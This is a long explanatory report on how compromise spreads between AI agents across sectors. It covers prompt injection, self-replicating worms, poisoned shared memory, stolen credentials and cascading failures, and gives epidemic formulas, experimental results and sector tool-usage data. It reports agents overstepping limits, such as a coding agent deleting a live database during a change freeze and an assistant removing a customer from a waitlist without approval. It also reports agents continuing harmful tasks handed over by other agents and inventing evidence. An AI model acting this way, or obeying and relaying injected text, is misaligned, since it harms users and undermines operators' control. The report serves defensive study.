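# Which deployment sectors let a compromised AI agent spread harm to other agents

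## What does it mean for a compromised AI agent to harm other agents?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it act, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents, and individuals use them to make bookings and sort mail. An attacker can take over an agent, a misleading document can divert it from its task, and sometimes an agent goes wrong without an attack. The damage may spread to other agents, because agents exchange messages, work on the same files, install the same software and trade in the same markets. How far it spreads depends on how the agents connect, which differs between software development, AI companies' own research systems, customer service, trading, medicine and personal assistants.

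### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes the loop that turns a model into an agent. The model plans a step, acts through one of its tools, observes the result and starts again. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without this loop as an agent, which excludes a chatbot that only answers questions. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, translates the model's text into actions and feeds the results back as text. The harness can also stop at set points and wait for a person's approval.

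The tools might be an email account, a database or a command line. Many agents also have a memory, meaning notes from earlier work that the harness later gives back to the model. An agent usually holds credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let software act under someone's authority. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, treats these permissions as the main measure of an agent's risk. It gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Some agents can also start other agents for parts of a task, so a single request may set several to work.

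### How an agent becomes compromised

A compromised agent is one that an attacker, a poisoned input or its own misbehaviour has turned away from what its operator wants.

Prompt injection is a weakness peculiar to language models, in which an agent wrongly treats text in something it reads as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it, and the model follows the instruction. Programmers can prevent a similar attack on databases because a database can treat whatever a customer types strictly as data. A language model doesn't separate data from instructions in this way, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore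 thinks developers may never fully remove prompt injection, and advises them to plan for the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools.

Supply-chain attacks, which predate AI agents, reach many victims by corrupting software or a service they all rely on. For an agent, the corrupted part may be an ordinary software package, a plug-in, or a tool that the agent uses through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data.

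An attacker with a stolen credential can act as an agent without influencing its model. The Australian guidance warns that attackers can exploit keys that organisations leave unchanged, protect badly or share across several agents. The agent may keep working normally while the attacker acts under its name and with its authority. The logs will look legitimate, and the systems that receive the attacker's requests cannot easily distinguish them from the agent's own.

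An agent can also misbehave without an attacker. In July 2025 a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave it alone. The case is one of 487 public records in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026). Ninety-two of the records involve a failure that no adversary triggered, and in 87 of those somebody suffered real harm. In a smaller case, an agent harmed a bystander. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the removal.

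### Five routes from one agent to another

Harm to an agent is shorthand for harm to the work it does. A harmed agent does something its operator does not want, or can no longer do its job. It may become compromised itself and spread the harm to others, or it may work correctly but act on bad information. Both cases require a link, which is any channel by which one agent can affect another, including a message, a shared file, a shared tool or a market price.

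A compromised agent can harm other agents by sending them messages. For example, an agent that reads invoices can tell the payments agent that a forged invoice is genuine, and the payments agent then pays it. The receiving model reads a message as text, so a message can carry a prompt injection as easily as a CV can. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a 2024 experiment by Lee and Tiwari, in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others during ordinary cooperation. If the text also makes each recipient send it on, it is a worm, which is malicious code or text that makes its host spread copies without further help from the attacker. Whether a worm keeps spreading or dies out depends on its reproduction number, the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises.

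A compromised agent can harm other agents through a shared file, memory or software package. For example, an office assistant saves the wrong bank details for a supplier in a shared address book, and a week later another agent sends money there. The two agents never exchange a message and need not run at the same time, which makes the harm harder to trace. Jing and colleagues note that it is also harder to undo, since a poisoned memory can stay in use after the agent that wrote it is gone. Shared files may also be the most common point of contact between agents today. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that agents working for different people in one organisation could interact through documents, calendars and codebases, while few organisations had connected their agents on purpose.

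**Harm can spread through a stolen credential.** If a company's booking agent and billing agent use the same key, a thief who takes it can get into the billing accounts as well. The billing agent can be harmed this way without reading anything. Theft is not always necessary. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a powerful key that slips from one agent to a less trusted one during a task handover, so that an attacker needs to fool only the less trusted agent.

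**An agent can harm others by changing a shared environment that they react to.** For example, a faulty trading agent sells heavily, the price falls, and other firms' agents sell too because their rules require it. No false message or malicious file passes between them. Each of the other agents does what its operator set it up to do, so a security check on any one of them might find nothing wrong.

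In a **common-cause failure**, many agents fail together because they share a faulty component, and the failure doesn't spread from one agent to another. For example, if a supplier sends a faulty update to the customer service agents of a hundred shops, they might all quote wrong prices. Reid and colleagues point out that AI agents are unusually prone to this because operators can run many copies from one specification, and any flaw in it appears in every copy.

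A common-cause failure, in which agents fail because of a component they share, can look like contagion. Timing is weak evidence of which occurred, because businesses install updates on different days, so a faulty update may also cause one failure, then a dozen, then hundreds. A better test is whether the other agents would have stayed sound if the first one to fail had been disconnected. If so, the harm spread from that agent. If they would have failed anyway, the cause is the shared component, and someone has to repair or withdraw it because cutting the links between agents won't help. The same test distinguishes common-cause failure from a cascade, in which one agent's failure causes others to fail, and those failures cause more.

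Supply-chain attacks can harm many agents with or without spreading from one agent to another, and a total count of victims does not distinguish the two cases. If an attacker corrupts a popular package and a thousand agents install it, the attack reaches all of them through that package, and none has infected another. The harm begins to spread between agents when one of those compromised agents corrupts a package of its own that further agents install.

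### What the OWASP categories cover

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), whose lists of leading software risks many security teams use, provides the nearest thing to a standard vocabulary for these problems. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published on 9 December 2025, includes two entries that deal directly with harm between agents (OWASP, 2025).

Entry ASI07 is insecure inter-agent communication. Sotiropoulos, who co-led the work on the list, defines it in a release-candidate wording as a "lack of encryption, authentication, or semantic validation of exchanges between agents", which allows tampering, replay of old messages or manipulation of goals. Semantic validation means checking whether a message's content makes sense, as well as who sent it. In the accompanying example, other agents accept an impostor as a peer over Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol agents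 use to find each other and hand over tasks.

ASI08, cascading failures, covers cases in which "a single fault or malicious event propagates across interlinked agents" and the harm grows as each agent acts in turn. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a security agent that mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack, which leads other defensive agents to accept the alarm and shut systems down. A cascade can start without an attacker, because the false alarm could be either planted or generated by the model in error. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises both published entries similarly.

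These definitions leave it unclear whether ASI07 covers the central case. Suppose the compromised invoice agent sends its false approval over an encrypted channel, under its own valid identity. The phrase "semantic validation" suggests that ASI07 applies. But Kumar and colleagues, who turned the categories into rules for sorting real cases, assign ASI07 only when someone injects, spoofs, replays, intercepts or alters a message in transit. Their rule excludes the invoice case because the message arrived exactly as the agent wrote it.

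ASI08 is looser still, because OWASP's short definition sets no threshold for how far a fault must spread. Kumar and colleagues accept spread across agents, sessions, workflows or a fleet, so a single agent that carries its own error from one session into the next can qualify. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes an audit rule that requires the same faulty content to pass beyond one agent. That would exclude the market sell-off, where only a price passes between agents. According to SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*, which OWASP helped produce, the full document describes a defect growing into "system-wide impact", which hardly fits a fault that stops after reaching two agents. Sotiropoulos's slides explain how a cascade works in almost the same words they use for memory poisoning, a separate entry. This may be a copying error, but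 it leaves the boundary between the two unclear.

In any case, the five routes do not match the list's entries one for one. Credential abuse, corrupted components and poisoned memory each have their own entry, but reactions through a market have none. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticizes the list more broadly for giving too little detail on how attacks appear in practice and for being hard to turn into specific controls. In a comparison of sectors, an incident report labeled "ASI08" deserves a closer look, but the label does not establish that one agent harmed another.

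### What counts as evidence

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announced the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and wrote that the ten entries were "not theoretical risks". They gave named cases for six entries, but not for ASI07 or ASI08. SC Media reports that the full document refers to malicious agents inserted into open directories to intercept data. Still, there is less public evidence of harm between agents than of harm to a single agent.

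The strongest evidence is an observed incident among agents, in which one agent's failure demonstrably changed what another did outside a test. Kumar and colleagues record harm as realised only if a real party suffered a consequence. When researchers showed in June 2025 that an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, Kumar and colleagues classed this as a demonstrated capability, because nobody had documented a harmed customer. Of the 285 records that came from research demonstrations or from researchers reporting flaws to vendors, five involved realised harm, compared with 179 of the other 202, which came from attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker.

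An observed incident in the same infrastructure that didn't involve agents comes next. If malicious packages have already spread from one programmer's computer to the next through a public software library, agents that use the same library with the same keys are exposed to the same route.

A controlled experiment ranks below a real incident, even one involving only human users, because experimenters decide which agents talk to each other, what permissions they hold and whether anyone is defending the system. In a real incident, the sector's own practice determines all of this. Experiments rank higher on the narrow question of whether a model will obey an instruction from another agent, because incidents among human users can't answer it.

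The weakest evidence is an argument from a system's design. In a typical example, the Australian guidance says that when one agent trusts another completely, an attacker who takes over the trusted agent can also harm the agent that relies on it, and further agents beyond that. The reasoning is sound, but it shows only that harm can spread this way and gives no estimate of how often it does.

Counting incidents will not give that frequency either. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn that their totals reflect who publishes. A single research site supplied the largest block of records, successful defences seldom appear, and a malware campaign gets one record however many victims it had. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that deliberate coordination between agents was rare, based on talks with a selection of companies that included marketplaces, insurers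 and financial firms. A sector with no recorded incidents may therefore have safe links between agents, or it may have hardly any links yet.

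## What decides whether a compromise dies out or spreads?

A compromise can keep growing if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number when they study diseases. It depends on how often agents are in contact, how often a contact passes the compromise on, and how long a compromised agent keeps running. Since 2024, researchers have measured some of these factors in the laboratory, mostly with small groups of agents.

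### The reproduction number

If the agents are much alike, the calculation is a single multiplication:

reproduction number = contacts per day × chance that a contact compromises the other agent × days until repair

A contact is any use of a link, such as reading a message or opening a shared file. In an invented company, each agent contacts six others a day, one contact in ten compromises the receiving agent, and staff need three days to notice and repair a compromised agent. The reproduction number is 6 × 0.10 × 3 = 1.8. The first agent compromises about 1.8 others, those compromise about 3.2 more, and after five rounds around 41 agents have been compromised in total.

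If the company reviews messages and this cuts the chance per contact from 0.10 to 0.03, the reproduction number falls to 6 × 0.03 × 3 = 0.54, and each round is smaller than the one before. The expected total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about two agents including the first. Repairing agents in half the time instead would help less. The reproduction number would be 0.9, and an average outbreak would reach ten agents before it died out.

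*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, 2026) applies this calculation to AI agents. It counts an agent as repaired if the agent corrects itself or if somebody isolates or resets it. The paper also separates the start of an outbreak from its growth. If a thousand agents make a thousand decisions each, and each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong unprompted, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. More reliable agents would make that first failure rarer, but they would not necessarily resist a bad instruction from another agent any better. A sector can therefore go a long time without a failure and still be vulnerable to a large outbreak.

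The simple formula doesn't account for growth slowing as an outbreak spreads and more contacts reach agents that are already compromised. It also leaves out chance. Even with a reproduction number of 1.8, roughly one outbreak in four would die out early by chance. Finally, it leaves out differences between agents. If half the company's agents ran a model that resisted the attack completely, only nine of the eighteen contacts over three days could succeed, and the reproduction number would drop from 1.8 to 0.9. For such mixtures, Wu and colleagues use a table showing how many agents of each type are compromised by one compromised agent of each type. The table's largest eigenvalue, the growth rate of the mixture as a whole, replaces the reproduction number.

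Common-cause failures fall outside the calculation altogether. A faulty update can disable a thousand agents while the reproduction number is zero.

### Why hubs matter

Some agents have far more links than others. An agent that hands out tasks to a team is one example, and such an agent is called a hub. A compromise is more likely to reach a hub than an ordinary agent, and it can go to more places from there. A standard formula from the study of epidemics on networks captures both effects:

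reproduction number = T(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩) / ⟨k⟩

Here k is the number of links an agent has, and the angle brackets mean an average over all agents. T is the chance that a compromised agent passes the compromise along a given link before somebody repairs the agent.

The formula comes from following a compromise along a randomly chosen link. An agent with 20 links is ten times as likely to be at the other end as an agent with two, because ten times as many links end there. A compromise that reaches an agent with k links has arrived through one of them, so it can spread through the other k − 1. The average of k − 1, weighted by the chance of reaching each agent, is (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩. Multiplying this by T gives the average number of further agents compromised.

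For example, take 100 agents, of which 90 have two links and 10 have 20 links.

- The average number of links is (90 × 2 + 10 × 20) ÷ 100 = 3.8.
- The average of the squares is (90 × 4 + 10 × 400) ÷ 100 = 43.6.
- If T is 0.1, the reproduction number is 0.1 × (43.6 − 3.8) ÷ 3.8, or about 1.05.

If the same number of links were spread evenly, so that every agent had about 3.8, the result would be 0.1 × (14.44 − 3.8) ÷ 3.8 = 0.28. A compromise would die out in that network, but it could keep spreading in the one with hubs.

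Which agents the company protects also matters. Making the ten hubs immune would lower the reproduction number from 1.05 to about 0.05, while making ten ordinary agents immune would lower it only to about 1.04.

The formula holds if the links are random apart from their number, every link has the same T, no transmission affects another, and the network is so large that paths rarely loop back. Real networks break most of these conditions. Agents work in teams, so a compromise often returns to agents it has already reached, which slows its spread. Many links also run in only one direction. With just 100 agents, the figure of 1.05 is rough, and comparing it with 0.28 is more useful than either number alone.

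### How readily one agent compromises the next

By 2024 researchers were testing whether agents could infect each other. Wu and colleagues describe two experiments from that year. In *Agent Smith*, a manipulated image in one simulated agent's memory spread through a population as the agents met in pairs. Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection*, mentioned earlier, did something similar with text. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) tested a worm that extracted confidential data from a group of AI email assistants.

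A compromise spreads at a given contact only if the compromised agent sends something harmful and the receiving agent acts on it.

OpenAI published evidence about sending on 25 September 2026, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its other models by attacking them, found prompt injections that made an agent do something harmful and also copy the injection into its own emails or files. In one case the agent deleted a folder of reports. The email and file tests used internal research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and a test in the workplace chat program Slack used GPT-5.5. All the tools were simulated, and OpenAI saw no effects outside them. In OpenAI's examples, one agent makes a copy but no second agent reads it and acts on it, so a reproduction number can't be calculated from them.

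Cross reports that OpenAI now trains its models against such copying. OpenAI also credits training with GPT-Red for a sixfold drop in GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection, but that test does not measure whether an attack spreads between agents.

Wu and colleagues tested whether agents continue harmful work that other agents pass to them. They wrote 20 scenarios, including refunds, software releases and medical communication, and ran each with an ordinary task, a direct request to do something harmful, and a harmful task that another agent had apparently already begun. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent carried out the harmful action.

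| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Harmful task already begun by another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Every model did more harm when it took over another agent's work than when it got the same request directly. A model's record of refusing harmful requests from users is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle another agent's unfinished work. Wu and colleagues recommend that an agent check its authority again whenever it takes over a task.

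The percentages are rough because each model ran each scenario only once per condition. With 20 runs, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. A version of Qwen with weakened safeguards wrote the harmful histories, which may not resemble what real agents leave behind. The test also covered only one handover, so it could not show a cascade.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) went further and measured together whether one agent passes a message on and whether another takes it up. The researchers, from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and EPFL, a Swiss technical university, studied messages that persuade an agent to adopt a goal or carry out an action and then pass the message on. The actions ranged from leaving an advertisement in a file to deleting a user's files. In one of their two designs, agents met in pairs and could exchange messages.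 After each meeting, the agents lost their memory of the conversation and kept only their files. A language model then judged whether the second agent had taken up the message and was likely to spread it.

The first compromised agent passed the message on in 61% of meetings. Agents further down the chain did so in 55% of meetings if the message had got into their standing instructions, which these agents could edit, and in 17% if it was only in their other files. At 55%, the number of compromised agents would grow if each met two new agents, since 2 × 0.55 = 1.1. At 17%, each would have to meet six.

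Whether the message spread depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never spread it, and warned the other agent even when the researchers had put the message into its own instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model is not reliably safer. Agents also spread the message less when they had work to do, mainly because they got distracted and forgot about it. They trusted messages less if they believed they were on a social network.

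A short warning worked best. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions, spread fell to nearly zero and stayed there when they tried to develop messages that would get past the warning. The warned agent often persuaded the compromised one to remove the message. This is encouraging because such a warning takes almost no effort to add. It may do less against a false invoice or a wrong figure, which doesn't look like a self-spreading idea.

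### Whether a compromise survives several hops

A message can persuade at first but fail when the next agent has to pass it on. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw this in their other design, in which six agents worked as a team on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One agent started with instructions to spread an ideology. Two of the ideologies were harmless (concern for whales, and for the welfare of AI systems), and two harmful (the supremacy of one country, and of AI over humans). Another agent counted as compromised only if its final notes clearly advocated the ideology.

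When the first agent could message the whole team, the harmless ideas spread widely across models. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Seriously harmful actions were rare even then. In one trial out of 20 in the AI supremacy runs with Gemini, agents escalated to the most serious action the researchers recorded.

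Adoption fell sharply when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest. In most trials the message did not spread past that second agent. Much of the spread in the fully connected team came directly from the first agent, so a high final count there is weak evidence that the message passed from one agent to the next.

The paired meetings gave a more worrying result. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed ideological messages for up to ten hops, and many lost their content along the way but spread about as well as before, so the harm can fade while the spread continues. In one chain, advocacy of American dominance turned into concern for the stability of the computers that the agents ran on. But some ideologies stayed largely intact, and messages that asked for a specific action spread at a nearly constant rate after a small drop at the second hop.

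The same methods failed on an imitation social network. Other posts diluted the message, and the agents were more suspicious. The researchers also looked at Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and found several attempts, none of which spread very successfully.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests in a more lifelike setting, an internal Microsoft platform with over 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, and had interacted with one another for weeks before the tests. They could post in a forum, send direct messages, trade goods and make payments.

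The worm test involved only six of these agents. A single message reached all six, and each disclosed its user's private data and forwarded the message to another agent. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. This took over 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the agents' users. Because each agent forwarded the message to only one other, it circulated within the group rather than spreading to more and more agents at once. The test doesn't show how far the message would have spread among all 100.

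In another test, which reached more agents, the researchers got one agent to post a false accusation against another and nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of those agents invented evidence. Most of them were working normally but acting on bad information, which is the milder kind of harm described earlier. Microsoft Research also noticed that a small fraction of agents had adopted habits that limited how far attacks spread.

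In a separate account, Microsoft contrasts this network, where even GPT-5 struggled, with a simulated marketplace where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection. The two tests used different models and attacks, so the comparison cannot settle whether networks are harder to defend than single agents, though they may be.

### What experiments show about topology

In *From Spark to Fire* (March 2026), Xie, Zhu and colleagues compared topologies, or patterns of who is linked to whom. They put five agents in a star (four agents around a hub), a one-way chain, or a group where everyone could read everyone else's messages. They gave one agent a meaningless codeword and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each topology. By the end, the codeword had reached every agent in the star, 98% in the fully connected group and 92% in the chain.

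The three results are similar, but Xie and colleagues found different reasons for them when they fitted a model to the data. In the chain, an agent that had the codeword had a 0.92 chance of passing it on each round. In the fully connected group, the chance per link was only 0.37, but each agent could receive the codeword from up to four others. If all four had it, the chance of picking it up in a given round was 1 − 0.63⁴, or about 0.84, so several weak links together can spread the codeword almost as well as one strong link.

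Xie and colleagues also give a threshold for early growth. An error grows if βρ(A) > δ, where β is the chance per round that it passes along a link and δ is the chance per round that an agent drops it. The term ρ(A), the largest eigenvalue of the table of who reads whom, measures how strongly the network feeds an error back into itself. It is 4 for the fully connected group of five, 2 for the star, and 0 for the one-way chain, where an error never returns to an agent that passed it on. An error in the chain should therefore not grow, but the codeword reached 92% of the agents.

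A threshold describes whether spread can sustain itself in a large network, but in a short pipeline an error needs only one pass to reach every agent. Similarly, all four agents in a team can end up compromised even when the reproduction number is below 1.

How far an error spreads also depends on which agent receives it first. Xie and colleagues gave an outdated notice to one agent in star-shaped teams of four, built with two common software frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI. When the supervisor received it, every agent adopted it. When a worker received it, adoption was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because the error could spread only if the supervisor adopted it first. In five of six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in teams where one agent was assigned to review the others' work.

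None of these groups had more than five agents. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, October 2026) covers 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents, but with a much simpler task. Pairs of agents try to choose the same word from two options, and each agent remembers its last five attempts. To keep costs down at this scale, Passaro and colleagues used recorded choice probabilities from four older models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) instead of running the models live.

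After a population of 10,000 agents had settled on one of two words, adding enough agents that always insisted on the other changed the convention. The fewest were needed when they occupied the hubs, the positions with the most links. In the network with the largest hubs, the median number needed was 3% of the population at the hubs, 16% at random positions, and 35% at the positions with the fewest links. In a network with more evenly spread links, the medians were 6%, 13% and 15%.

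Tests in which every agent can talk to every other may also overstate how large a minority is needed to overturn a convention. In the study's Phi-4 runs, a randomly placed minority had to make up 26% to 29% of a fully connected population, but only 10% to 13% of a sparse network with four links per agent. Most of the models showed the same tendency. The exception was Llama when the established word was the one it preferred, where the sparse network required a larger minority than the fully connected one.

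None of this measures compromise directly. In the word game an agent usually switches after several disagreements, whereas in Microsoft's test one message was enough. A worm would not need 3% of the population at the hubs to start spreading. But the advantage of hubs appears in the formula, in Xie and colleagues' small teams and in these large simulations, so it is one of the better-supported findings about spread.

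### Stopping and repairing an outbreak

Xie and colleagues built a defence that checks each claim in a message before other agents see it and sends false claims back to the agent that wrote them. Averaged over three frameworks and three kinds of attack, the defence kept the final result clean in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how strict it was. When agents reviewed their own messages instead, the figure was 32%.

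When the researchers switched off the defence's ability to block messages, it kept only 3% of results clean, against 2% with no defence at all. Noticing a problem did almost nothing unless the system could also stop the message. Human review probably has the same limitation, because a person who reads the logs the next morning can shorten the time until repair but cannot lower the chance that a contact succeeds. The defence also had a drawback, since its strictest setting processed over four times as much text per usable result as self-review did.

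Delaying a correction lets contamination accumulate, because agents build on each other's work. In another test, Xie and colleagues counted the rounds of contaminated work before a correction. They found one round when the correction came at the second step, about three at the fourth, and about four at the sixth.

How quickly a compromised agent must be repaired depends on how often it contacts other agents. Suppose it makes a contact every five minutes, and each contact has a 1% chance of compromising the other agent. If nobody is watching for nine hours overnight, it makes 108 contacts and compromises slightly more than one other agent on average. A repair time that would be excellent for an office of human workers can be too slow for AI agents.

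Repairing agents one by one may not be enough either. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that once a sizeable share of a network is compromised, operators would have to reset most of those agents at about the same time, or the rest would compromise the repaired ones again. Copies in shared files cause the same problem, because a file can still expose other agents after the agent that wrote it is repaired. The formula should therefore count repair as complete only when these copies are gone.

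### Do planted messages say anything about real deployments?

In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the first message, so a sceptic could say the results show little beyond how agents behave in artificial conditions.

The studies themselves offer considerable support for this view. Xie and colleagues found that false claims they inserted plainly almost never survived to the final result, with one framework as the main exception. When they disguised the claims, success rose to between 77% and 100% in five of the six frameworks. High rates of spread can therefore depend on an attacker's skill. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their agents usually had little to do when activated, could edit their own instructions and had ten or more turns to talk. They had also selected messages that spread well on two particular models. They judge the present threat to be real but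 limited, partly because attackers have easier options. In many of today's teams of coding agents, an attacker who takes over one agent already has access to the machine they all share, and so doesn't need to persuade the others.

But real attackers also plant messages, and they can practise until something works. An experiment that begins with a planted message doesn't measure how often a first compromise happens, but it can still show what happens next. Some tests also didn't rely on a polished attack. Xie and colleagues used a meaningless codeword that spread to nearly every agent, although repeating a harmless word is a much smaller step than deleting files. Microsoft's agents had weeks of ordinary activity before the test. The experiments may also understate the danger in some ways, because the runs were short and the agents had few tools.

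The objection is right about the absolute numbers. Putting the 55% from *Mind Viruses* into the formula would not give a reliable reproduction number for hospitals. Wu and colleagues say that contact rates, repair times and the reproduction number itself have to be measured in running systems, and none of these studies did that for a sector. The objection is much weaker against comparisons within one experiment, where the message stays the same and one condition changes. Moving an error from a worker to the supervisor, adding a warning, or allowing a defence to block messages made large differences. Such comparisons can help rank sectors, even if nobody can yet say how large an outbreak in any of them would be.

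### A checklist for comparing sectors

The formulas and experiments yield seven factors, most of which raise or lower a term in the reproduction number. These terms are multiplied together, so a sector with many links can still be safe if contacts almost never pass on the compromise, and adding up points for each factor would be misleading. Privileges are partly an exception because they also determine how much damage each compromised agent does.

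| Factor | What to find out | Effect on spread |
|---|---|---|
| Number of links | How many other agents an agent normally reaches, and whether there are hubs | More links mean more contacts, and hubs can push the reproduction number above 1 even if the average agent has few links |
| Shared tools | Whether agents use the same files, memory, software packages or accounts | Shared tools create contacts without any messages, and can also cause many agents to fail together |
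| Privileges | What an agent may change, spend or disclose, and whether it can write to things that other agents read | Broad privileges increase the damage from each agent and open more ways to pass a compromise on |
| Speed | How fast agents act compared with the people or systems that could stop them | Faster agents make more contacts before repair |
| Human review | Whether a person has to approve an action before it takes effect | Review lowers the chance per contact if the reviewer can block the action and notices the problem |
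| Similarity of models | Whether most agents run the same model with similar instructions | A message that works on one agent is likely to work on the others |
| Ease of reversal | Whether operators can undo an agent's actions and find every copy it left behind | Quick and complete reversal shortens the time until repair and prevents a second outbreak |

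## How connected are agents in each sector today?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the links between agents in any sector. The nearest substitutes are a census of the tools that developers make for agents, a large sample of what agents do with tools, and consultations about how companies arrange their agents. Software development is far ahead of every other sector in both the census and the sample.

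### Which tools agents can use

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute counted 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools all came from MCP servers, small programs that each offer agents one or more tools.

Stein searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and Smithery, a public directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. After Stein removed duplicates, entries that no GitHub user had starred, and entries that were not MCP servers, 19,388 remained. A language model then sorted each tool into one of 12 fields of work and labelled it as a perception tool, which reads data; a reasoning tool, which analyses data; or an action tool, which changes something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email.

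A published tool may have no users, so Stein also collected download figures from NPM and PyPI, two large public libraries of software. The figures covered 3,854 of the servers, about one in five.

| Field of work | Share of published tools | Share of server downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Software development and other IT | 67% | 90% |
| Business management, finance and customer service | 18% | 5% |
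| Scientific research and technical analysis | 5% | 3% |
| Art and culture | 3% | under 1% |
| Education and human resources | 1% | under 1% |
| Healthcare | 1% | under 1% |

The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same research, reports that 14% of tools are for finance and business management. The paper reports 18% of tools and 14% of servers. None of these figures measures trading alone, because the field also includes online shops, customer records and search-engine marketing.

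Healthcare's 1% comes to 1,642 tools. People agreed with the language model's choice of field for 74% of the tools they checked. This is enough to show that software leads by a wide margin, but the true share of a small field like healthcare could easily be half or double the figure in the table.

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The rise was steeper among tools from registered companies, from 21% to 71%. Much of it came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Action tools can spread harm because they let an agent change things that other agents read. But Stein had download figures only for whole servers, and assumed that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. The 65% therefore describes what newly installed tools could do, and action tools may have made up a smaller share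 of actual use.

Downloads were also heavily concentrated. On NPM, 13 servers (the top 1%) accounted for 79% of all downloads, and on PyPI the top 1% accounted for 43%. A faulty version of one of these servers could therefore cause failures across many sectors.

The one indirect link between agents in these data is that coding agents help make the tools that agents in other sectors install. In January 2025, 6% of newly published servers showed signs that an AI coding tool had helped write them. By February 2026 the share was 62%. An error by a coding agent could therefore end up in a tool used by an accountant's or a hospital's agent, though Stein did not measure how often that happens.

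Finance makes up a small part of this census, but its tools can do more lasting damage. Stein found 47 servers with tools for making payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Many of them handle cryptocurrency, where payments may be irreversible. The medical tools, by contrast, tended to support lower-stakes work, such as processing images, and did not authorise prescriptions.

### What agents do with their tools

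Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines actual use through 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent. Anthropic drew the calls at random from its public API, the service through which other companies build products on its Claude models. It then used Claude to assess what each call was for, how risky it was and whether a person was involved.

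Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Customer service, sales, finance, business intelligence and online commerce each made up no more than a few per cent. SME Pilot (2026), a secondary summary of the study, gives 4.0% for finance and accounting and 2.2% for customer service.

About 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The true share is probably lower, because Anthropic checked Claude's judgments by hand and found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Involvement fell as the work got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. A person can be involved without approving each action, so the 73% cannot be used directly as the share of contacts that somebody could block when calculating the reproduction number.

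Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is reassuring about permanent damage but much less so about spread, which depends more on whether anything else read a change before somebody reversed it. An agent can correct a wrong figure in a shared spreadsheet in seconds, but another agent may already have read the figure and paid an invoice because of it. Anthropic could not observe whether changes were read before they were reversed.

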